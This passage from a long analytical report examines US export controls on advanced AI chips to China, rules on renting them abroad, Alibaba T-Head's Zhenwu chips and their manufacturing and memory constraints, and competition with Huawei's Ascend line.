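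The H20 avoids all of these. Its TPP of 2,368 is 32 points below the limit of 2,400. Its processor has an area of about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9, also below the 3.2 threshold.

| Chip | TFLOPS in FP16 | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Zhenwu 810E, lower estimate | 119 | 1,904 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 |
| Nvidia A100 and A800 | 312 | 4,992 |
| Zhenwu M890, three times the 810E | 356 | 5,696 |
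| Zhenwu M890, press figure | 600 | 9,600 |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 |
| Nvidia Blackwell, in the GB200 NVL72 | 2,500 | 40,000 |

On these two estimates, the M890 is well above the threshold of 4,800. Even the lowest estimate in the section on the M890, 300 TFLOPS, gives exactly 4,800, which the rule also covers. An American company would therefore need a licence to export a chip like the M890 to China. The threshold does not stop Alibaba from selling its chip in China, but it does limit which foreign foundries can make it. The M890 has 2.4 to 4 times the TPP of the H20, so Chinese buyers who need fast arithmetic now have little reason to want the H20.

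However, TPP does not measure memory bandwidth, and the H20 runs models much better than its TPP suggests. Its memory is faster than even the H100's, and memory speed matters most when a model generates its answer. This may be why The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says he checks out Nvidia memes* puts the H200 at only about twice the H20's performance, although the H200's TPP is 6.7 times as high.

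### The H20 in 2025

In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, persuaded the president to lift the ban and agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue, according to Observer's *Nvidia Tops Wall Street Estimates* (2025). In late August Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that Washington had still not written this arrangement into regulation. She expected $2 billion to $5 billion in H20 sales that quarter if the restrictions eased.

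By then Beijing was also restricting Nvidia's chips. Observer reports that the Chinese government had banned the H20, citing security risks, and that Nvidia had reportedly stopped making it. Beijing probably also wanted to promote Chinese chips. It had been pressing companies to use them since October 2024, well before this dispute, and the H20 was the Nvidia chip that competed most directly with them.

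### The H200 and its conditions

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, as *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) recounts. The decision followed a meeting with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Huang. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, the thinking in Washington was that H200 sales might slow China's push for its own chips, while the ban on the newer Blackwell generation would preserve the American lead.

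The regulation came into force on 15 January 2026. Until then, BIS had presumed that it would refuse applications for such chips. According to BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it now reviews them case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. The H200 meets both limits, but Blackwell, with a TPP of around 40,000, does not. The exporter must also show that:

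- American customers will not have to wait longer for their own orders;
- shipments to China will not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the US;
- an independent laboratory in the US will test the chips before export;
- the Chinese buyer will screen its own customers and keep unauthorized users out.

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the testing requirement forces Nvidia to bring the chips into the US first, where they incur a 25% tariff. This route also avoids the legal doubt raised by the 15% arrangement for the H20, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports but allows tariffs on imports.

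The rule kept BIS's presumption of refusal for Chinese companies' sites outside China, so Alibaba had a better chance of getting an American licence for H200s in Hangzhou than for the same chips in its data centre in Singapore.

After the offer, China's National Development and Reform Commission and Ministry of Industry and Information Technology called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to ask how many H200s they needed and for what. Tom's Hardware, citing The Information, reports that officials were considering import limits and might require buyers to show that they were also investing in Chinese accelerators.

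### The position when the M890 came out

On 20 May 2026 Alibaba had US permission to buy Nvidia's H200 chips but had not received any. It was one of ten approved Chinese buyers, along with Tencent and ByteDance, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The Next Web reported that none of the chips had shipped, although H200 export licences had been on the agenda when Trump and Xi met in Beijing earlier that month. NDTV reported on the day of the launch that Beijing had tightened its scrutiny of companies that used foreign chips such as the H200.

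Washington barred the Blackwell chips outright, but it had approved the H200, which is faster than the M890 on every estimate. American law therefore explains only part of the gap that the M890 was meant to fill. Beijing's resistance is the more likely reason the M890 did not have to compete with the H200.

Some H200s did reach China later in the year. Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, in the quarter ending 25 October. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, a Reuters account, reports that several large internet companies obtained about 10,000 H200s each. Around 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

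If Nvidia had sold all 600,000 stored chips in that quarter for $2.4 billion, each would have cost $4,000, a fraction of the price of an H200. Most of them must therefore have been sold in other quarters or still be unsold.

According to Republic World, Beijing's motive is to reduce dependence on American technology. The small deliveries fit this explanation better than a security concern, since a government that believed the chip was dangerous would be unlikely to allow it in batches of 10,000. Beijing seems to be rationing the H200, so that leading companies get some for their most demanding work and buy Chinese chips for the rest.

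### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could also use Nvidia's best chips by renting them in data centres outside China. The 2023 rule barred exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but it did not say whether this included renting out the chips' computing power. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

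The Carnegie Endowment (2026) concluded in May that Alibaba and ByteDance seemed to have used this route, training their most advanced models primarily on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Alibaba has not said how much of Qwen's training runs on its own chips, but this finding suggests that the share was probably small for the largest models up to then.

The US began to close such routes on 31 May 2026, eleven days after the M890's launch, when BIS (2026) issued guidance telling exporters to seek licences for shipments to Chinese-owned companies abroad. The guidance let data centres keep using chips they already had. The status of these companies had been unclear for about a year because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era system of worldwide chip licences. An industry source told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of advanced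 chips may have reached Chinese-linked companies abroad in that time, according to The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole*.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

The May guidance covered chips that Chinese companies owned. BIS released a rule on rented chips on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. The agency's press release says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule (BIS, 2026), which is unusual for a Commerce Department rule.

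Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the US if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, Chinese-owned companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. Whether the rule applies depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so it covers a data centre in Norway that serves Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) wrongly limits the rule to data centres in countries under an American arms embargo.

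In terms of H100s, the limit is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

The limit for shipments without a licence is only 300 Blackwell chips, or about four of Nvidia's NVL72 racks, which is very little for a company that trains large models. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let exporters ship more than twice as much without a licence.

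Sites that share their workloads count as one data centre under the rule, so an operator can't stay below the limit by spreading a customer over several buildings. Access through an intermediary also counts towards the limit. A data centre that already has its chips needs permission before it starts selling Chinese companies more than the limit. If a data centre can't or won't give enough information about its customers, the supplier is presumed to know of a violation. National Law Review (2026) details these duties.

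Separately, suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil for any use. BIS considers the risk of diversion to China higher than normal in these countries. Recipients with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. The exemption covers only this licence, so an American cloud company in Malaysia still needs permission if it rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers.

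The limit on rented computing exempts systems that only rank, filter or suggest products and content. Alibaba could in principle use rented Nvidia chips to run recommendations on its shopping sites, but not to train Qwen, because the exemption excludes any system that generates new content. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, the rule also does not currently cover data centres inside the US, and BIS will probably clarify this.

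Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", according to the rule as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This could cut off their supply of new chips, but it does not require them to disconnect customers. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) adds that BIS has not explained how it will decide on applications, or what happens to a data centre that applies in time and receives no answer.

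The rule may not survive a challenge in court. BIS used to advise that selling computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. Congress has not passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill BIS had supported that would have given it power over such services. WilmerHale therefore finds it unclear whether BIS has the authority for every part of the rule.

BIS now also argues that the 2023 rule already covered some rentals, and that suppliers needed a licence wherever a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. BIS wants companies that broke this requirement to report themselves, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). This claim may be a bigger threat than the new limit to a data centre built mainly for one Chinese customer.

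### Nvidia's halt and the responses in China

On 17 November, the day after BIS released the rule, Kress told investors that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper chips to China. She had become interim chief executive the week before, when Huang resigned in a scandal over alleged espionage and chip diversion. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that she gave no reason for the halt, and she did not say whether it was permanent. ChinaTalk has since reported that the board reinstated Huang under pressure from Trump, which makes it harder to predict Nvidia's policy and how strictly Commerce will enforce the new rule.

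The halt cost Nvidia little, since the $2.4 billion was about 2% of its revenue that quarter. Rented chips are a much bigger business. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Kress expected no effect on total revenue because other customers were waiting for the same chips. But if Jefferies is roughly right, Chinese companies were getting far more computing power from rented chips than from the H200s they could buy.

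Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said on 18 November that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training schedule for his company's next models. Alibaba said a day later that the rule could affect some of its plans for data centres abroad and that it was still assessing the consequences, Hürriyet Daily News reports. The rule may affect Alibaba more than its statement suggested, as the consultant Paul Triolo counts it and the start-up Moonshot among the developers that rely more heavily on overseas data centres, according to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*.

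The Chinese government called the rule "economic coercion", and its Commerce Ministry promised countermeasures without naming any.

### Do the controls slow Chinese AI or speed up Chinese chips?

Supporters of the controls argue that China's AI companies still depend on American chips and can't replace them soon. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington that favors tighter controls, published the most detailed estimate in October 2026. ServerNews reports its figures, in which China's total includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad:

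| In H100 equivalents | 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| All computing power available to China | 4.6 million | 8.8 million |
| Rented abroad | 1.0 million | 2.8 million |
| Share rented abroad | 22% | 32% |

The forecast for 2027 predates the November rule. It also attributes about 65% of the computing power to American-designed chips, so even if renting stopped entirely, China would still have many American chips that it had bought or smuggled.

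ChinaTalk estimated the rented share at more than a third in April 2026 and about a fifth in November. It had rebuilt its model before the second estimate, so the difference does not mean that Chinese companies rented less. It estimates the share at a third of the computing power suitable for training the most advanced models, because rented chips sit in larger clusters than Chinese ones. This figure is more useful for judging the new rule.

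Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found numerical patterns typical of Blackwell chips in the published parameters of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group. These companies could only have rented or smuggled such chips. Nobody outside Alibaba can apply the same method to Qwen3.7-Max, because its parameters are not available for download.

The new rule may already be slowing some developers. The Chinese company Zhipu has delayed the release of its GLM-5.5 model from November, and a source told Reuters that the restrictions could push it into 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot said that without overseas computing, the company's major releases might come more than a year apart instead of about six months apart. Lin attributes both accounts to anonymous sources. But GLM-5.5 was behind schedule so soon after the rule took effect that something else probably caused the first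 delay.

The strength of Chinese models weakens this case. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts them about six and a half months behind American ones, even though the US has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated that China had access to about an eighth of the world's computing power, in which case the US could have at most seven times as much. ServerNews gives the ratio of 16 for computing power used in training, which could explain the difference. On either figure, China's large chip deficit has delayed its models only slightly. Part of the reason may be distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one.

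A lack of money also limits Chinese companies. Chan, an expert on Chinese technology who testified before a US House committee in April 2026, compared Alibaba's $53 billion over three years with the about $80 billion Microsoft spent on AI in 2025 alone. Export controls therefore do not explain all of the computing gap. This argument applies more to start-ups than to Alibaba, which has since increased its spending.

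Opponents of the controls reply that the restrictions give China's chipmakers customers they would not otherwise have. Lau made this argument when he told investors that all Chinese companies would eventually have to rely on domestic chips, which he said were improving very fast. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that DeepSeek plans to use Huawei's Ascend 950 as the main platform for training its next model, V5, in 2027. A leading developer would be unlikely to go to the trouble of moving its training to a new chip if it could freely buy Blackwells. But Singh adds that other large Chinese companies still depend heavily on Nvidia's software for training.

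As long as Chinese factories and memory suppliers can't keep up, additional demand will mostly mean longer waits for chips. Feith, who argues for strict controls, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will produce computing power equivalent to 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026, about 1 to 2% of the US figure of 6.89 million.

The history of the H20 and H200 also weakens the claim that selling more American chips would hold back Chinese ones. Washington offered both chips, but Beijing rejected the H20 and rationed the H200. If Washington lifted the controls, T-Head would probably still have a protected market. One can argue that Beijing became so determined to favor Chinese chips only because the controls had shown how vulnerable it was. The timing partly supports this, since Beijing's known requests to buy Chinese chips came two years after the first American rule. But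 Alibaba founded T-Head in 2018 and released an AI chip in 2019, so the controls cannot be the original reason for its chip business.

Both effects can be real because they work at different speeds. A developer that loses a rented cluster in February 2027 has less computing power for its next model, while Chinese chipmakers benefit from a new customer only over several years. The November rule makes it harder for Alibaba to train Qwen but easier for it to sell the M890.

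## Who makes the Zhenwu chips, and how many

T-Head designs the Zhenwu chips but has no factory. SMIC, China's leading foundry, most likely makes them, though Alibaba has never named the manufacturer. By spring 2026 T-Head had shipped 560,000 Zhenwu chips, most of them probably 810Es. Together they do about as much arithmetic as 67,000 to 134,000 of Nvidia's H200s. The supply of high-bandwidth memory probably limits T-Head's output more than the supply of processors does.

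### The foundry

According to Sophia, The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that Alibaba's inference chip was made in China, unlike an earlier Alibaba AI processor, presumably the Hanguang 800, which the Taiwanese foundry TSMC made.

In September 2025 TrendForce, citing EE Times China, reported that the chip used a Chinese 7-nanometre process and 2.5D packaging, which places the processor and its memory stacks side by side on a base that connects them. ("7-nanometre" names a generation of technology, not the size of any part.) In May 2026 ServerNews wrote that Alibaba's accelerators use processes that Chinese factories can run without lithography machines under American control. It also mentioned SMIC in relation to Counterpoint's doubts about supply.

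Alibaba has confirmed much less. In November 2026 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that its AI infrastructure plan up to 2030 depends on a domestic supply chain for T-Head's chips, according to 凤凰网's *阿里CEO吴泳铭：AI算力仍供不应求* (2026). He did not name the foundry, and Alibaba has not disclosed the process, packaging firm or memory supplier for either the 810E or the M890.

SMIC is the best guess for the M890's manufacturer, mainly because the alternatives are less likely. TSMC would need an American licence to make a chip this powerful for a Chinese company. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts SMIC's capacity for 7-nanometre and finer processes at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. The other advanced Chinese factories it describes are dedicated to Huawei, which is unlikely to give capacity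 to a rival.

A teardown could settle the question, because measuring the chip's layers under an electron microscope would reveal the process used to make it. Nobody seems to have published a teardown of a Zhenwu chip, perhaps because the chips sit in data centres and are hard to buy. Press reports are weaker evidence. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million processor dies for its Ascend chips from TSMC, in violation of export controls, while SMIC was still struggling to start production.

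### Small features without extreme-ultraviolet machines

Chip factories use light to print patterns onto silicon, and shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. The most advanced machines use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and it is not allowed to sell them to China, so SMIC uses deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light at 193 nanometres.

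Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, took apart Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip to see how SMIC copes. The chip comes from SMIC's newest process, called N+3. Its transistors contain thin upright ridges about 32 nanometres apart, which is too fine for a DUV machine to print in one go. The measurements suggest that SMIC prints lines 128 nanometres apart, coats both sides of each line and then removes the line itself, which leaves two lines in place of one. Doing this twice gives four times as many lines:

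128 nm ÷ 4 = 32 nm

These methods let SMIC pack transistors about as densely as TSMC does in N6, an older 7-nanometre-class process. However, each additional step costs money and can introduce a defect or a misaligned layer. Ahmad and Wagner conclude that N+3 does not match N6 in cost or maturity. Some of N+3's metal lines are closer together than those in Intel's latest process, but Ahmad and Wagner call this a cherry-picked measure.

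If SMIC makes the 810E at all, it almost certainly uses an older process than N+3. Alibaba's software supported servers with the chip in spring 2025, months before the first phones with N+3 chips came out. SMIC had been making phone chips with the previous process, N+2, since 2023. The M890 could be made with either process.

### Why large chips are harder to make

The yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. If defects fall on the wafer at random and any defect ruins a chip, the yield depends on the chip's area and the number of defects per square centimetre:

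yield = e^(−area × defect density)

The Kirin 9030 measures about 140 square millimetres. T-Head has not published the area of its chips, so the table uses an assumed area of 600 square millimetres for an AI chip, which is less than the H20's 814. About 90 chips of the assumed size fit on a standard wafer. The defect densities are examples, because SMIC does not publish its own.

| Defects per cm² | Yield, 140 mm² phone chip | Yield, 600 mm² AI chip | Good AI chips per wafer |
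|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 87% | 55% | 50 |
| 0.2 | 76% | 30% | 27 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 5% | 4 or 5 |

TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) judged in March that N+3 could make production-quality phone chips but was not a viable option for data-centre chips. It expected low yields on these much larger chips because of the limits of DUV and the newness of the process. A larger chip is more likely to contain a defect, so at 0.5 defects per square centimetre, a factory can still sell half its phone chips but has to throw away nineteen out of twenty AI chips.

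Designers often avoid some of these losses by including spare processing units, so that a chip with a defective unit is still usable. They can also build a processor from two smaller dies and test each die before joining them. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, a wafer of 300-square-millimetre dies yields about 44 good ones, enough for 22 processors instead of four or five. It is not known whether T-Head does this.

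TechInsights' analysis is narrower than its title suggests. SMIC already makes large AI chips for Huawei on its older 7-nanometre process. Patel and colleagues call the yields poor, but they expected SMIC to produce enough dies for well over a million Ascend chips in 2025. China can therefore build data-centre chips, though each one takes more silicon than it would at TSMC.

### What the 560,000 chips are

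Alibaba first disclosed its shipments in March 2026. T-Head had delivered 470,000 of its GPUs by February (TrendForce, 2026). At the summit in May, the company put the total for the Zhenwu series at 560,000. TrendForce dates this figure to the day of the summit, but 聯合新聞網 reports that Gao Hui, a vice-president of T-Head, gave it as the total up to April. Gao's date is probably right because it comes from the company, and it implies that T-Head delivered about 90,000 chips in two months.

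Peddie mistakenly applies the 560,000 figure to the M890. Alibaba had only just presented that chip, so the total can include a few early M890s at most. It probably excludes the Hanguang 800, because Alibaba's figure in March was for GPUs and the Hanguang is a different type of chip. If so, almost all of the 560,000 must be 810Es, including any variants.

The market research firm IDC counted more than 600,000 chips shipped by the end of March, according to 聯合新聞網, a higher figure than T-Head reported for April. IDC may define a shipment differently or may have estimated too high. T-Head has no obvious reason to understate its sales, so its own figure is safer to use.

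Alibaba has since updated its published count of outside customers from over 400 to over 650, but it has not updated its chip total. The latest public figure in November was still 560,000 chips, according to IT之家's *阿里巴巴 CEO 吴泳铭：千问已在平头哥芯片训练下一代模型* (2026). Nobody outside the company can tell how many M890s it has shipped.

Not all of these chips went to outside customers, although some summaries of the announcement suggest they did. Wu said in March that more than 60% of the T-Head chips in Alibaba Cloud's operations served external customers, according to HK01's *阿里巴巴業績會｜多項重磅AI雲業務指引!* (2026). If that share applies to all the chips, at least 336,000 served customers and up to 224,000 served Alibaba itself. Alibaba often owns the chips that serve customers too, and rents them out.

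The named customers include China Telecom, the carmaker FAW Group and Shanghai Pudong Development Bank, according to Chen. Alibaba has also given some figures by use:

- In May Alibaba's public cloud had over 100,000 Zhenwu cards, and more than 30 carmakers and self-driving companies were using the chips for development, according to *T-Head's Self-Developed AI Chips Gain Traction in Auto Industry* (2026).
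- In August banks, insurers and other financial companies were using over 100,000 cards. Spread over some 150 institutions, that is about 670 each.

Adding the data centres in Xining and Shaoguan brings the total to about 226,000 cards, if there is no overlap. That is well short of 336,000, but two of the figures are minimums, and many customers have never appeared in an announcement.

T-Head's revenue also suggests that much of its output stays within the group. In March Alibaba put it at about 10 billion yuan a year. At the rate implied by the two shipment totals, T-Head would deliver 540,000 chips a year:

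10 billion yuan ÷ 540,000 chips ≈ 18,500 yuan per chip

That is roughly $2,700, which is very little for an accelerator with 96 GB of HBM. T-Head may charge its parent low prices, the revenue figure may leave out internal deliveries, or shipments may have been unusually high that spring. On 11 September, T-Head applied confidentially to list in Hong Kong. Its prospectus should contain audited sales and may include some information about its main suppliers.

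### The same chips on Nvidia's scale

T-Head is much further behind Nvidia than unit counts suggest. The table counts all 560,000 chips as 810Es and uses the two estimates of that chip's FP16 speed from the Sanjiangyuan contract, 119 and 237 TFLOPS.

| Basis of comparison | 560,000 810Es equal |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic, lower estimate | 67,000 H200s |
| Arithmetic, higher estimate | 134,000 H200s |
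| Memory capacity | 381,000 H200s |

The roughly 600,000 H200s stored in Hong Kong have about 4.5 to 9 times the combined arithmetic speed of all the Zhenwu chips shipped by April. T-Head's total is equivalent to 27,000 to 53,000 Blackwell chips at 2,500 TFLOPS each. T-Head's shipments over more than a year are less than 1% of the Institute for Progress's estimate for American production in 2026 alone.

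The comparison by memory is much kinder to T-Head, but it covers only capacity and not bandwidth.

### The shortage of high-bandwidth memory

T-Head does not seem to need much of SMIC's capacity. At 27 good chips per wafer, the middle row of the yield table, 560,000 chips take about 21,000 wafers, which SMIC could process in two weeks. Making them at the worst yield in the table would be expensive but possible. It would take about 124,000 wafers, or nearly three months of SMIC's entire advanced capacity, which Huawei, the chip designer Cambricon and others also want.

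Memory is harder to replace. Almost all HBM comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the US. On 2 December 2024 BIS announced controls on exports of advanced HBM to China and required full compliance by the end of the month. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent seven million stacks to China between the announcement and the deadline. Together with earlier deliveries and stacks from other suppliers, this gave China a stockpile of 13 million. More stacks arrived after the deadline, soldered to non-functional chips so that buyers could remove them, though Patel and colleagues believe this particular route has closed.

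They calculated that the stockpile was enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and expected it to run out by the end of 2025. T-Head must have either used some of it too or had its own source. An 810E with 96 GB probably carries six 16 GB stacks, so 560,000 of them would contain about 3.4 million stacks, a quarter of the stockpile.

China hopes to get domestic HBM from ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), its main manufacturer of ordinary memory chips. As of September 2025, CXMT had not yet shipped much HBM. Patel and colleagues forecast about two million stacks for 2026 and thought CXMT would probably be able to make HBM3E, the generation after HBM3. No reliable public count exists of the HBM it has made since.

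The evidence from 2026 is about CXMT's ordinary memory. Ahmad and Wagner found its chips in some of Huawei's Kirin 9030 phones and judged their process to be about one generation behind that of the Samsung chips in others. Samsung has made that newer generation in volume since 2022. CXMT can make good memory dies, but for HBM it must also thin them, stack them and connect them through thousands of tiny vertical holes. A single bad die or connection can ruin the stack.

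T-Head's recent pace is hard to explain with CXMT's output alone. Making 45,000 chips a month with six memory stacks each would take 3.2 million stacks a year, more than the forecast for all of China. Either foreign memory supplies lasted longer than Patel and colleagues expected, CXMT has beaten the forecast, or T-Head could not keep up this pace.

### Where 144 GB per M890 could come from

The M890 most likely carries six 24 GB stacks of HBM3. With older 16 GB stacks it would need nine, which would be awkward to arrange around a processor. Alibaba could have bought the HBM3 before the controls took effect, or it could be buying it now from CXMT or through smugglers. Public evidence isn't enough to tell which, and Alibaba may well use more than one source.

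The stockpile is the easiest explanation for the memory in the first M890s, since T-Head would have needed memory for testing long before the May 2026 launch, but it cannot support rising production for years. If CXMT made two million suitable stacks and T-Head got all of them, leaving none for Huawei, they would be enough for about 333,000 M890s.

The next chip, the V900, makes the problem worse. It has 216 GB of memory, according to IT之家, which would take either nine 24 GB stacks or six 36 GB stacks, a size from the HBM3E generation. T-Head therefore needs either 50% more stacks per chip or higher-capacity ones.

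### The reported cost of parts

A September 2025 TrendForce report relayed a claim that the parts for a T-Head card cost 40% less than for an imported H20, and that the saving let Alibaba Cloud halve its inference prices. The report gave no amounts, and it is unclear whether the comparison is with Nvidia's cost of parts or with the price Alibaba would pay for an H20. If it is the price, much of the saving is Nvidia's profit margin.

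The cheaper card alone cannot explain the price cut. A 40% saving on the card would allow at most a 40% price cut even if the card were the only cost of running a model, and Alibaba also has to pay for the rest of the server, electricity and buildings. Better software or a lower profit margin must account for the remainder.

The figure is also out of date for the M890, which has more and probably newer memory. In August 2026 Alibaba's finance chief, Xu Hong, attributed part of that quarter's high capital spending to rising prices for chip components, according to 李 in *阿里电话会：AI年化收入突破495亿*. Designing its own chips still saves Alibaba a supplier's margin, but a memory shortage can offset much of that saving.

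### What the November rule changes for manufacturers

The American rule of 16 November 2026 also covers foundries and the firms that package chips. BIS presumes that certain logic chips from advanced processes are restricted data-centre chips unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. National Law Review explains that the new rule removes two ways of doing so if the designer is in China or has its ultimate parent there. In general, the manufacturer now needs a licence to deliver restricted chips to any destination unless BIS has approved or authorized the designer itself.

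T-Head could not easily have used TSMC for the M890 even before the rule change. The rule matters more for its less powerful chips, such as server processors and perhaps the ICN Switch, if it has them made abroad. A foreign subsidiary would not help, because BIS considers the parent company as well as the designer's location. The rule affects Chinese foundries that supply Chinese customers much less, which gives T-Head another reason to move all its production to China.

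### What Alibaba expects for 2027 and 2028

In August 2026 Wu told investors that demand for computing power would continue to exceed supply and that M890 sales would grow in the second half of the year. He also said that a "second-generation" T-Head chip would go to the foundry and enter production in the same period, according to TechNode's *Alibaba expects second-generation T-Head chip to tape out and enter production* (2026). He probably meant the V900, since the M890 was already on sale.

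In May, T-Head planned to release the V900 in the third quarter of 2027, but in September it moved mass production forward to the first quarter. If the foundry received the design only in the second half of 2026, T-Head has little time to correct a serious fault. At the same conference, Wu predicted a large increase in T-Head's annual shipments over the next few years, according to am730's *雲棲大會杭州開幕 阿里國產晶片真武V900 料明年首季量產* (2026), but gave no number.

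On 19 November, the day the new American rule took effect, Wu said that work on domestic computing power was ahead of management's expectations, Yicai reports. But he also said that 2027 and 2028 might be the tightest two years for computing power in China, according to HK01, and that the rule would affect the following year's products and services. Both statements can be true if Alibaba is losing access to foreign chips faster than T-Head can replace them.

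Accounts of the call differ on when the J900, the chip after the V900, will enter mass production. Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* gives 2027 for both chips, while HK01 gives 2027 for the V900 and 2028 for the J900. HK01's version is more plausible because in May T-Head had scheduled the J900 for the third quarter of 2028.

Wu expects cloud revenue to grow by 30 to 45% in the next fiscal year and by more than 50% again in 2028, once domestic chips arrive in volume. This forecast depends on foundry and memory supplies that Alibaba does not control. It also comes from a company preparing to sell shares in T-Head.

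According to Yicai's report on the call, T-Head is to supply most of the AI chips Alibaba adds after 2027. T-Head's best chips will go first to training Alibaba's own models and to close partners, and Alibaba will also buy chips from other Chinese brands for inference. Outside customers who want V900s in 2027 may therefore have to wait or accept a different chip.

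## T-Head and Huawei in the Chinese AI chip market

Huawei is T-Head's biggest Chinese rival. In the first half of 2026, it shipped about four times as many AI chips in China as T-Head, and those chips probably had ten to twenty times as much computing power in total. The M890 compares fairly well with Huawei's current chips, but Huawei links far more chips into one system than T-Head does. Both companies need the same scarce memory, and Huawei seems to get most of it.

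### The M890 and Huawei's Ascend chips

Huawei calls its AI chips Ascend, and its main one in 2025 was the 910C. *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), a keynote at Huawei's annual conference, announced a successor, the 950, in two versions with the same processor. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, when a model reads its prompt, and gave it cheaper, slower memory. The 950DT, due in the fourth quarter of 2026, has faster memory for training and for decode, when a model generates its response.

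The table adds figures from *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) and from a 2026 analysis of Huawei's chips by the research institute Epoch AI. The M890 figures come from Alibaba.

| | Zhenwu M890 | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | Source for Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 144 GB | 128 GB | 128 GB | 144 GB | Epoch AI |
| Memory bandwidth | **not published** | 3.2 TB/s | 1.6 TB/s | 4 TB/s | Epoch AI |
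| Peak speed in FP16 | **not published** | 781 TFLOPS | not given | not given | Patel and colleagues |
| Peak speed in FP8 | **not published** | no FP8 | 1,000 TFLOPS | 1,000 TFLOPS | Xu |
| Peak speed in FP4 | **not published** | no FP4 | 2,000 TFLOPS | 2,000 TFLOPS | Xu |
| Inter-chip bandwidth | 800 GB/s | 800 GB/s | 2,000 GB/s | 2,000 GB/s | Xu |

The 910C's speed is the 300 PFLOPS of a 384-chip system divided by 384. Its inter-chip bandwidth follows from Xu's statement that the 950's is 2.5 times as high. Epoch AI lists half as much bandwidth for both Huawei chips because it counts only one direction. Alibaba's 800 GB/s for the M890 probably counts both directions, so the M890's links are probably as fast as the 910C's, which Epoch AI lists at 400 GB/s.

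The M890's estimated FP16 speed of 300 to 712 TFLOPS is 38 to 91% of the 910C's. The 950 is a closer match. If the M890 runs FP8 twice as fast as FP16, as Nvidia's chips typically do, it would reach 600 to 1,424 TFLOPS in that format, so it could be clearly slower or clearly faster than the 950, which reaches 1,000.

This is partly because the 950 is a smaller chip than the 910C. According to Epoch AI, Huawei went from two dies of about 665 square millimetres to two of about 400, probably to get better yields from SMIC. The 950's improvements come mainly from new number formats and faster links, so a customer who needs FP16 may well be better off with the 910C.

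Memory bandwidth matters more for writing long answers. Rough estimates for the M890 range from 2.4 to 4.9 TB per second, all well above the 950PR's 1.6 TB per second. The 950DT's 4 TB per second falls within that range.

Peak speeds from different companies should also be compared with caution, even when the format is the same. Huawei's official FP16 speed rose from 320 TFLOPS for the original Ascend 910 to 400 for the 910B. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that a quarter of that gain came from including the vector units, which do simpler arithmetic on lists of numbers. Huawei had previously counted only the units that multiply matrices. T-Head has not said what it counts when it calls a chip three times as fast as the last one.

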